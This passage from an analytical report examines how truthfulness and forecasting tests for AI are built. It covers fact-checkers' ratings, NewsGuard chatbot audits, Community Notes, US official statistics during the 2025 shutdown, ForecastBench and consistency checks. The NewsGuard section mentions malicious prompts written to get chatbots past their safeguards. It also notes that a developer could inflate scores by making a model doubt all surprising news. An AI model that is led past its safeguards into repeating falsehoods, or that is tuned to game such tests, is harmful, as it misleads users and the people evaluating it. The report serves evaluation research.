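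| Trump's claim, April to June 2026 | PolitiFact's rating | Label if "Mostly True" counts as true | Label if only "True" counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US produces more oil than Saudi Arabia and Russia combined | Mostly True | True | False |
| The typical 401(k) retirement account gained almost $30,000 in 13 months | Mostly False | False | False |
| Consumer confidence is "way up" | False | False | False |
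| Gasoline prices fell "very substantially" that day | False | False | False |
| His cognitive test showed "extreme intelligence" | False | False | False |

A chatbot that answered "false" every time would score 80% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so it would probably score well on a larger dataset too.

PolitiFact uses "Mostly True" for a statement that is accurate but needs clarification. For example, the figure for a country's oil output depends on whether it includes the liquids that come with natural gas. A chatbot that explains this qualification gives a better answer than one that just says yes, but both get the same mark if the only labels are true and false. One remedy is to keep the original ratings and penalise near misses less. If the six ratings are equally spaced from 0 to 1, "Mostly True" is 0.8. The penalty is then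 (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for answering "True" and (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.36 for answering "False".

"Missing context" does not fit on this scale. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, describes a genuine video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 that people shared with a caption wrongly saying it showed the march in May 2026. If a dataset keeps only the video and the label "false", a chatbot that correctly calls the footage real will be marked wrong.

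The test maker therefore needs to save the exact question the fact-checker answered. Gigafact, an American project, makes this easier by having local newsrooms write "fact briefs", which answer a narrow question with yes or no. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) lists newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and San José among the recent additions. Their briefs could also supply some of the local questions that national news leaves out.

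### Fewer projects and less money

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The company had paid outside organisations to rate posts, and could show poorly rated posts to fewer people. Nearly 160 projects were taking part worldwide, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. The programme continues in other countries, but the Oversight Board's *Community Notes* cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts for 2026 with less money. Meta funds the board to review its moderation decisions.

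Further cuts are likely. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections, in 16 Latin American countries. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta hopes the notes will make its fact-checking programme unnecessary, but it has given no date.

The Duke Reporters' Lab counts fact-checking projects around the world. In 2025 it found 10 new projects and more than 30 that had stopped. The total was 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after nearly 20 years, when its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

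Later counts may show a smaller decline, because the lab keeps finding projects it had missed. Its 2025 census counted 451 projects at the end of 2024, and a year later the lab raised that figure to 464. A similar correction to the latest figure would remove about half of the drop. Even without that correction, there are more than twice as many projects as in 2016, when the lab counted about 180.

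In February 2026, 141 organisations in 71 countries answered the survey behind the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*. Of those that described their finances, 76% said they were vulnerable or in crisis. In 2025, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff, while 23.4% added some. Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue, down from 45.5% in 2024. Organisations that had already closed could not answer, so the survey probably understates the damage.

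The share of organisations that checked claims fell for every topic in the survey, including from 75.2% to 55.5% for climate science and from 95.6% to 86.1% for public health. The survey counts organisations rather than articles, and the network does not know whether the organisations lacked staff or chose to narrow their work. For test makers, this narrower coverage matters more than the 6% fall in tagged articles, since 250 articles a day is plenty for a test.

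Audiences grew at 62% of the organisations. Short videos were the most popular way to reach new people, and fewer organisations named written fact-checks as effective than in 2024. If a fact-checker publishes a video without an article, there may be no page to tag and no written evidence for a test maker to read.

New sources of income can also change what fact-checkers examine. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had relied mainly on Meta, now works with companies and government bodies, including the police on a project about scams (Francisco, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, 2026). Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, says the center protects its editorial independence. A test maker should still look for a second source before using the center's verdict on a claim about the police.

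### Free to read and free to copy

Fact-checks are much easier to obtain than articles from publishers that block the Internet Archive. In the survey, 96.4% of organisations had no paywall for any of their fact-checks. 62.8% left their pages open to AI companies' crawlers, 14.6% blocked them, and the rest were not sure. Only four of 137 organisations (2.9%) had an agreement with an AI company.

This openness helps anyone checking a label, but it leaves fact-checkers with little to sell. A paywall would defeat much of their purpose, because readers would have to pay for the correction to a claim they could see for free. At the conference that Jacobson covered, the media executive Peter Erdelyi suggested selling services instead, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers. That could pay salaries, but test makers couldn't use the findings if the insurers kept them private.

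Publishing a verdict openly also shortens the time it is useful for testing AI, because a chatbot with web search can find it as soon as it is online and later models may train on it. Huo reports research suggesting that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers about the same claims.

Since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters have put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors. Before publication, for example, most of the models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. Every model that had made this mistake gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. The first answer is therefore a better test of whether a model can judge a new claim, while the second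 partly tests whether it can find Full Fact's article. Some errors remained after publication. For example, two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI and Google both objected that it had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Both objections are fair. Google also said that it retested the same claims on Gemini's website and that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But by then Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles, so the retest does not show how it would have answered before they were published.

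### NewsGuard's chatbot audits

The ratings company NewsGuard also tests chatbots on claims it has already debunked. It takes them from its catalogue, False Claim Fingerprints (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Each audit uses 10 claims about the news. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers write three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. They record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer.

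Chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The rate rose partly because developers had made chatbots less likely to decline to answer and had given them web access, which exposed them to unreliable sites. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested them again in May but gave no overall rate in its public announcement.

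The comparison between years is weak, though, because the result depends heavily on which 10 claims NewsGuard chooses. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the rate was only 20%, a month before it reached 35%. An audit of 11 chatbots with 30 prompts each produces 330 answers. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But each claim accounts for 33 of the answers, and one convincing falsehood can mislead many chatbots at once, so the real margin is larger. Each chatbot's score rests on only 30 answers. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which are 3 and 5 wrong answers.

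The malicious prompts also raise the rate. According to unpublished figures seen by the German broadcaster DW, about 16% of answers to neutral and leading questions were wrong. If that had also been true in January 2026, the malicious prompts would have had to produce wrong answers about 52% of the time to bring the average to 28%. The 16% figure is more relevant to an ordinary user who asks about a rumour.

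Google objected that the questions in the propaganda test NewsGuard ran with NPR were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The test asked a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims, and included no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that repeated a falsehood and added a warning six paragraphs later therefore failed.

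Google is right that such a failure rate is a poor measure of a chatbot's overall accuracy. Suppose that 1% of news questions concern a debunked claim, and a chatbot gets 28% of those wrong and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 5.2%, barely above the 5% it would be if nobody asked about debunked claims. But the 28% is still useful to know, because a false report about a war or an election can do harm even if few people ask about it.

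A more serious weakness is that every claim in these tests is false. A chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, and a developer could raise a model's score by making it more suspicious of all surprising news. NewsGuard could detect this by mixing in true reports that sound equally unlikely. NewsGuard also licenses its data to AI companies, so a customer's chatbot may have had access to the catalogue the questions come from.

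### Agreement and bias

Fact-checkers usually agree on whether a claim is broadly true or false. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another American site, and found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims after adjusting for minor differences in ratings. Test makers who use a coarse scale get more reliable labels, because fact-checkers agree on them, but lose the difference between "True" and "Mostly True".

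When Meta ended the US programme, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the 2026 conference that fact-checkers had faced this charge despite making "every effort to be fair and nonpartisan". Fact-checkers can still be biased despite such efforts, but critics can use the sources required by the network's rules to repeat a check and point out any mistakes. Borenstein and colleagues write that the fact-checkers only judged whether claims were true and had no influence over Meta's moderation policies.

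These replies are about the verdicts, not the choice of claims. A fact-checker could rate every claim fairly and still check one party's doubtful statements more often. The five verdicts in the table are all about Trump, so a test made from them would not measure how a chatbot treats false claims by Democrats.

Test makers could balance the claims by party, or use only verdicts that fact-checkers of different political leanings agree on. The second option is becoming harder in the United States. The conservative Daily Caller stopped updating its Check Your Fact site in April 2025. The Dispatch, another conservative outlet, added only one piece to its fact-check section between October 2025 and June 2026, though it hopes to restart fact-checking.

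### Community Notes as a substitute

Meta built its Community Notes on the open-source system of the social network X. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm does this by splitting each rating into parts:

Predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

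If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters reject it, the last term accounts for the split, so the note's helpfulness stays low and the note remains hidden.

A published note is therefore one that people with different views accept. Such notes are often correct, but acceptance does not guarantee it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another study in which notes and fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed.

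Coverage is a bigger problem. X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which at least one was proposed. Notes have also tended to appear after about 80% of the activity on a post is over. This delay matters a great deal to readers but less to a test maker, who can wait a few days for a label. Missing notes matter more to the test maker, because if raters remain divided on a post, it never gets a label. On Instagram, only 3% of the content that the news agency AFP had debunked also received a note, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026).

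In its response to the Latin American test, the Oversight Board argued that notes cannot replace fact-checking because they often rely on it. Borenstein and colleagues examined 664,000 English notes from X and found that at least 5% linked to a fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other wider narratives were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check. The researchers conclude that people cannot produce good notes without relying on professional fact-checking. Their figures do not fully support this, since about 93% of the helpful notes had no such link, although some writers may have read a fact-check without citing it.

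The notes depend far more on ordinary reporting. An earlier study that Borenstein and colleagues cite found that 55% of the links in notes led to news sites. A volunteer in a town without a newspaper would have the same trouble finding evidence as a test maker would.

AI now writes many of the notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a note-writing program from SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. The program uses versions of the company's Grok model, and in June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. People still decide which notes appear, and they seem to like the AI-written ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) analysed 108,169 ratings and found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred notes from Li and Bakker's AI writer to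 human ones. But the raters judged helpfulness, and a person can rate a note helpful without opening its link.

Testing a chatbot against a label taken from an AI-written note is partly circular, most obviously if the chatbot is Grok. X marks AI-written notes, so a test maker can leave them out. Among posts with a note rated helpful, 42% had only AI-written notes. The other 58% had at least one note by a person, but raters did not necessarily find that note helpful.

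## Official statistics and the missing October 2025 figures

Fact-checkers often settle a claim about oil output or petrol prices by looking up an official figure. Test makers can use that figure directly as a label. Government agencies publish thousands of taxpayer-funded data series on a fixed timetable, and anyone can read and copy them for free. Survey staff and instruments collect the data, so these labels don't depend on reporters. But in autumn 2025 a US government shutdown sent many of the survey staff home, and some of the October figures were never collected.

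### From a data series to a question

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting test with many questions made by filling in a template. One question asks whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. Once Météo-France, the national weather service, has published both temperatures, a program compares them and records the answer.

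*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) states the task formally. If *Y*(*f*) is the value on the forecast date and *Y*(*r*) the value on a later resolution date, the forecaster has to estimate:

P(*Y*(*r*) > *Y*(*f*), given the data up to *f*)

The label is 1 if the later value is higher and 0 otherwise. ForecastBench has questions about each series at up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so one series can give eight labels. These labels carry less information than those from eight unrelated questions, because a share price that doubles in the first month will probably still be higher after three months.

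ForecastBench now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from five data sources:

- FRED, a database of economic series run by a branch of the US central bank
- DBnomics, which collects series from statistical agencies and other bodies
- Yahoo Finance, for share prices
- Wikipedia, for facts such as chess ratings
- ACLED, which counts protests and violent events around the world

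ForecastBench scores forecasts on a market question against the platform's latest price until the platform gives the question its final label. It scores forecasts on dataset questions against the latest published value.

These labels have to be fresh too, because models train on old data series as well as old news. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from share prices, weather readings, electricity use and prediction markets. Models predicting share-price trends performed on average 147% better on data from before their training cutoffs than on new data.

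Forecasters may still need news reporting even if the labels can be produced without it. In LEAF, reading about recent events improved the commercial models' trend forecasts by 30%, but in the first round of ForecastBench, news articles did not help.

### Human and AI scores on ForecastBench

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

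| Forecaster, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

AI systems have since caught up. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In early results on dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

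The leaderboard now uses a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. On 11 August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6% on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6%, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). A forecaster who copied the market price shown with each question would have scored about 70.9%.

A one-point lead means little, because the human score is based on only 57 resolved market questions and about 110 dataset questions, which yielded 521 labels because they were asked at several dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes two further points. The superforecasters answered in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. AI developers also now know which data sources the questions come from. Good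 Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points are correct. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, acknowledges the first point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### What nobody collected in October 2025

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures US prices and employment, stopped most of its work. Its staff collect prices for the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the main measure of inflation, mostly by visiting or telephoning shops, and a visit in November does not show what a shop charged in October.

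Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* and Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* together show what became of the October figures:

| Figure for October 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| CPI for all items, and for all items except food and energy | Never published |
| Other consumer price indexes | Mostly never published; the bureau could recover a few that do not depend on surveys |
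| Unemployment rate and other household-survey figures | Never collected |
| Real earnings (pay adjusted for inflation) | Never published |
| State and metropolitan unemployment | Releases cancelled, because the household data were missing |
| Payroll employment | Published on 16 December with the November figure |
| Producer prices | Delayed until 14 January 2026 |

The missing October index also affects other months. Without it, the bureau could not give a one-month change for November, and anyone calculating annual inflation for October 2026 from the published index has no October 2025 figure to compare with.

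To calculate the November index, the bureau had to put something in the gap, so it carried forward the last price it had for each item. For rents this went back to April, because the bureau surveys each group of homes every six months. The October rent index therefore showed no change, and the correction came in April 2026, when the bureau returned to the same homes. It treated twelve months of rent increases as if they had happened in six. If rents were rising by 3% a year, the usual monthly rise would be about 0.25%, but the April calculation would give:

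1.03^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.49%

A question asking whether rents rose by more than 0.3% that month would get the label "Yes" only because of the shutdown. The bureau had announced how it would calculate the figure, so a careful forecaster could have predicted the label from the bureau's website without knowing anything about rents.

### Bets on a figure that never appeared

Several prediction markets were already set to resolve on the missing figures. Under the rules given in Accrue's *October Inflation*, a market on annual inflation would be resolved using the bureau's October report, due on 13 November. According to Struct, 190 people traded $143,000 on one contract in that market. Kalshi had a contract on whether the CPI would rise by more than 0.2% in October, and traders put the chance at 44% (Barchart's *Markets bet on whether CPI will rise more than 0.2% in October* (2025)).

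It is unclear how either platform settled these contracts. Refunding the bets would have been the most accurate choice, since there was no figure to settle them by. The equivalent for an AI test is to drop the question.

Even a question about the gap was ambiguous. The play-money market *CPI data released for October 2025* would resolve to "Yes" if the bureau officially released "the October 2025 CPI data" by the end of January. The bureau never published the main index, but it planned to release a few component indexes in December. Most people would probably call that a "No", but the rule did not specify how much data had to be released.

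Bond investors were better prepared. Contracts in a $7 trillion market for inflation-linked securities had contained untested rules for a missing CPI for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025). For the US Treasury's own bonds, the rule extends the last index by one month at the previous year's average rate:

October index = 324.800 × (324.800/315.301)^(1/12) ≈ 325.604

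The formula uses the indexes for September 2025 and September 2024. Its result is 0.248% above the September 2025 index, which rounds to 0.2%. If Kalshi had used this formula, "more than 0.2%" would have been true before rounding and false after it. The formula is a fair way to pay bondholders, but its result is a poor label because it uses no data from October.

Software can also misread a missing value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' database shows a dash for each one, according to *BLS handling of missing data*. A program that reads the dash as zero would show unemployment falling from 4.4% in September to zero in October. The question in ForecastBench's Abbeville example resolves once the data is published, so a question with the same wording about a figure that never appears would stay open indefinitely.

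### Which estimate counts

Even figures that do appear can change. The bureau first estimates payroll employment before all the employers in its survey have replied, then revises the figure in each of the next two months. Later it also checks the estimates against tax records. The change in US employment for June 2025 shows how much this can matter:

| Date published | Change in June | Did employment rise by more than 100,000? | Did it rise at all? |
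|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | +147,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 | No | Yes |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 | No | No |

A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of any rise would score 0.04 using the July or August figure and 0.64 using the September one.

Prediction markets and ForecastBench handle revisions differently. A contract on the September 2025 unemployment rate, listed by Struct, ignored any revision after the first release, which lets the market pay out at once and keeps the label fixed. ForecastBench, by Karger and colleagues, uses the latest available data, which is usually closer to the truth but can change a model's score long after the forecast. Either approach is reasonable if forecasters know the rule. A truthfulness test also needs a rule for revisions.

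Revisions can also produce a wrong label when a question compares a new figure with an old one. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employment had grown by 73,000 in July, and it lowered its estimates of growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. The new July total was therefore 185,000 below the June total published a month earlier. A program that had saved the old June total and checked whether July's was higher would have recorded "No", although the bureau had just reported growth. Both totals should come from the same release.

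For the June question, a complete rule could read: "Use the seasonally adjusted monthly change in total nonfarm employment from the first Bureau of Labor Statistics report that gives a figure for June 2025. Ignore later revisions. If there is no figure by 31 October 2025, cancel the question." The words "first report that gives a figure" would also have worked for October's payroll figure, but "the October report" would not, because the figure came out in the November report.

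### The dismissal of the commissioner

Hours after the bureau published the revisions on 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. A test maker who relies on one agency for hundreds of labels has reason to worry, because a government that could change the agency's figures could make many labels wrong at once.

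Several safeguards make that difficult. Career staff collect and calculate the figures, and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are complete. The bureau also publishes its methods. When it explained why it had carried October's prices forward, it said it did not want to introduce "last minute, unvetted judgment" and that a major change of method would require public notice and a comment period. Payrolls also have an outside check, because employers report their staff numbers to the states for unemployment insurance. Invented payroll growth would eventually conflict with those records, but the CPI has no equally complete check.

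The figures published since the dismissal show no sign of political editing. In September the bureau reported that employment had fallen in June, and in December it reported a fall of 105,000 for October, neither of which helped the president. This is good evidence that those releases were not politically edited, but it doesn't rule out such editing under a future commissioner.

Betting gives people another reason to interfere with the figures or leak them. A payroll contract in Solflare's *Jobs numbers in October 2026* bars employees of the source agency from trading and closes at 8:29 am, a minute before the bureau's usual release time.

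A shortage of money and staff is the more immediate risk, since a lack of funding left the October figures uncollected. *BLS cancels October CPI report amid prolonged government shutdown* (2025) reports that the bureau lost nearly 25% of its staff between February 2025 and the shutdown. That figure is uncertain, because the report also describes the shutdown as ongoing after it had ended. But the bureau had already stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo during 2025, and the White House had proposed cutting its 2026 budget by about 8%. With fewer price collectors, the bureau has to estimate more of the prices behind each index. The index still comes out on time, so a test maker who reads only the headline number would not notice the change.

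### Conflict data compiled from news reports

ACLED depends on journalism for its figures, although it looks like the other data sources in ForecastBench. Its researchers read news reports, along with accounts from local organisations, international bodies and selected social media channels, and enter each protest, battle or attack in a database. Because no instrument counts protests in Niger, somebody has to notice one and write about it before ACLED can record it.

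In 2024 ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions in ForecastBench's collection, or 74%. Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers from each source, so ACLED should account for only about a fifth of the dataset questions in a given round. One of ForecastBench's question templates is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from one month to the next.

If *c* is the share of events that ACLED's sources report, then:

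Recorded change = (events later × *c* later) / (events earlier × *c* earlier) − 1

Suppose there are 20 protests in the first month and 25 in the second, an increase of 25%. The sources report 80% of them in the first month but only 60% in the second, because a local radio station has closed. ACLED records 16 protests and then 15, so the label is "No". If coverage had stayed at 80%, ACLED would have recorded 20 in the second month, and the label would have been "Yes".

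The error can also go the other way, because the number of recorded events can rise faster than the number of actual ones when foreign reporters arrive to cover a crisis. ACLED reduces this problem by using local organisations, and its researchers can add events they learn about later. The latest data, which ForecastBench uses, therefore gives a better label than the first count, though it will still omit any protest that nobody described.

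Test makers should therefore treat ACLED's counts as partly dependent on news coverage. If reporters have just left a place, a drop in recorded violence there is weak evidence that violence actually fell.

### What official data can settle

Official data works best for things that an agency measures repeatedly under a fixed definition, such as prices, employment, temperatures and births. It can also cover places that have lost their newspapers. The bureau publishes employment figures for US counties, including rural ones, but they take months to appear. The figures for April to June 2025 were due on 3 December, and the shutdown delayed them until 19 December.

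The same regularity limits the range of questions a test can include. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* argues that relying on recurring sources such as weather and share prices makes questions less diverse and less useful. The paper instead used AI agents to research and resolve 1,499 questions about a wider range of events. This approach again depends on published accounts, and it makes the labels partly circular because AI helps determine the answers against which AI is tested.

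A series also rarely shows why its numbers changed. The county figures may show that a rural county lost 200 jobs in one quarter. They do not identify the employer, because the bureau keeps individual firms' answers confidential, and they cannot show whether the managers had promised to keep the plant open. Someone would have to talk to the people who worked there to find that out.

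## Scoring forecasts when no outcome is known

The outcomes of some ForecastBench questions won't be known for ten years. Other questions can never be resolved, such as whether a factory would have closed anyway under a different tax. Researchers score answers to such questions with two families of methods. Consistency checks test whether one forecaster's answers contradict each other. Peer prediction and related methods reward people for answers that other people's answers support.

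### Forecasts that contradict each other

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find a model's mistakes when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is bad, though the check doesn't show which.

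Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of this kind. If P(*A*) is the probability that a forecaster gives to event *A*, four of the rules are:

- Negation: P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1.
- And: P(*A* and *B*) is no higher than P(*A*) or P(*B*), and no lower than P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1.
- And-or: P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* or *B*) + P(*A* and *B*).
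- Conditional: P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A* happens) = P(*A* and *B*).

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and gives its negation 0.55 in a separate conversation. If these are the prices of contracts that each pay $1 if their event happens, a trader can sell one of each and collect $1.15. Exactly one of the two events must happen, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both.

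Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices move as the trader trades. For the negation rule, with *p* for the event and *q* for its negation, this is:

Violation = −2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The violation in the example is about 0.023. The threshold for failing is 0.01, which is roughly the violation for a pair of forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but their violation is 0.057.

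### How well the checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent models are also accurate by comparing violations with Brier scores on two sets of questions that had already resolved. Lower is better for both measures. In the table, 1 would mean that violations rise exactly in line with Brier scores, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
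|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

In the combined figures, the profit measure correlated with Brier scores only slightly better than did error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that contains no forecasts. The correlations for MMLU were 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random variation expected of a consistent forecaster, did clearly better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Both results come from a small group of models from 2024.

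A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and also passes the "and" and "and-or" checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check tracked accuracy best.

Consistency checks cannot catch a forecaster who is certain of one detailed but false account. If a model gave zero probability to any missile having got through near Beit Shemesh, and answered every related question accordingly, its answers would never contradict each other.

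### Newer models

Recent models do much better on simple consistency checks than earlier ones did. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in 11% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's did so in 53%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on two simple checks, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites research in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

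Models still give contradictory forecasts on harder consistency checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five recent models broke the rule for joint events in at most 10% of cases, but when a quantity in the question changed, they moved their probabilities in the wrong direction 28% to 33% of the time.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the recent returns of a share and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They calculated the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar (correlation 0.91). Some models had training cutoffs after the dates they were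 asked about, so memory may have helped their accuracy.

Consistency also depends on how the test maker asks the questions. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less consistent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. A test maker therefore has to ask related questions in separate conversations, because a model given them together can adjust its answers to agree.

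These studies compare whole models. For choosing which answers to distrust, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, is more useful. In one task, seven models read reports on a claim from several sources, along with each source's track record. Each model estimated the probability of the claim directly. In separate conversations, it estimated whether a source was careful and how likely the claim was in either case. The direct answer should equal:

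P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless)

Potash used records generated from a known formula, so the correct probabilities were known. In every model, the gap between the two sides of an answer correlated with its error, at 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two estimates of one probability differ, at least one must be wrong.

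The check finds less inconsistency in the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap averaged 1.5 percentage points, and 2 of its 130 answers had a large gap. On the scale that Potash used, the model's average error was about four times its average gap, so most of its mistakes were consistent with its other answers.

### What correcting a contradiction achieves

Correcting a contradiction is certain to improve the average score, but only slightly. If the forecaster in the first example lowers 0.60 and 0.55 by the same amount, to 0.525 and 0.475, the pair's average Brier score improves by about 0.006 whether or not the event happens. If it does happen, the forecast for the event itself scores worse at 0.525 than at 0.60, so the improvement comes entirely from the forecast for the negation.

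Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected itself in a similar way. It became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success on ForecastBench in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on several related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. The training relied partly on the outcomes of earlier questions, so the version that improved accuracy still needed known outcomes.

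### Paying people for answers that others support

Peer prediction needs several people who have each seen something. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it for settings such as product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). Each person reports what they observed. The organiser uses the report to estimate the probability that another person will report the same thing, and pays the first person according to how accurate that forecast proves.

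Suppose two residents separately check whether the council has repaired a road. A resident who sees a repair has an 80% chance that the other will report one, and a resident who sees none has a 30% chance. The organiser knows these figures and uses the Brier score as a penalty:

| What the resident saw | Expected penalty for telling the truth | Expected penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|
| A repair | 0.16 | 0.41 |
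| No repair | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Each resident does better by being honest as long as the other is honest. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

An organiser will rarely know such percentages. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids the problem by asking each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

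Answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of residents say that the council repaired the road, and the typical guess was that 20% would say so, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. "Not repaired" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although most people chose it. People also earn points for accurate guesses. Bayesian truth serum works because people treat their own experience as evidence of what others have seen. Someone who saw the repair will expect others to underestimate how many people saw it, and so will expect the honest answer to score well.

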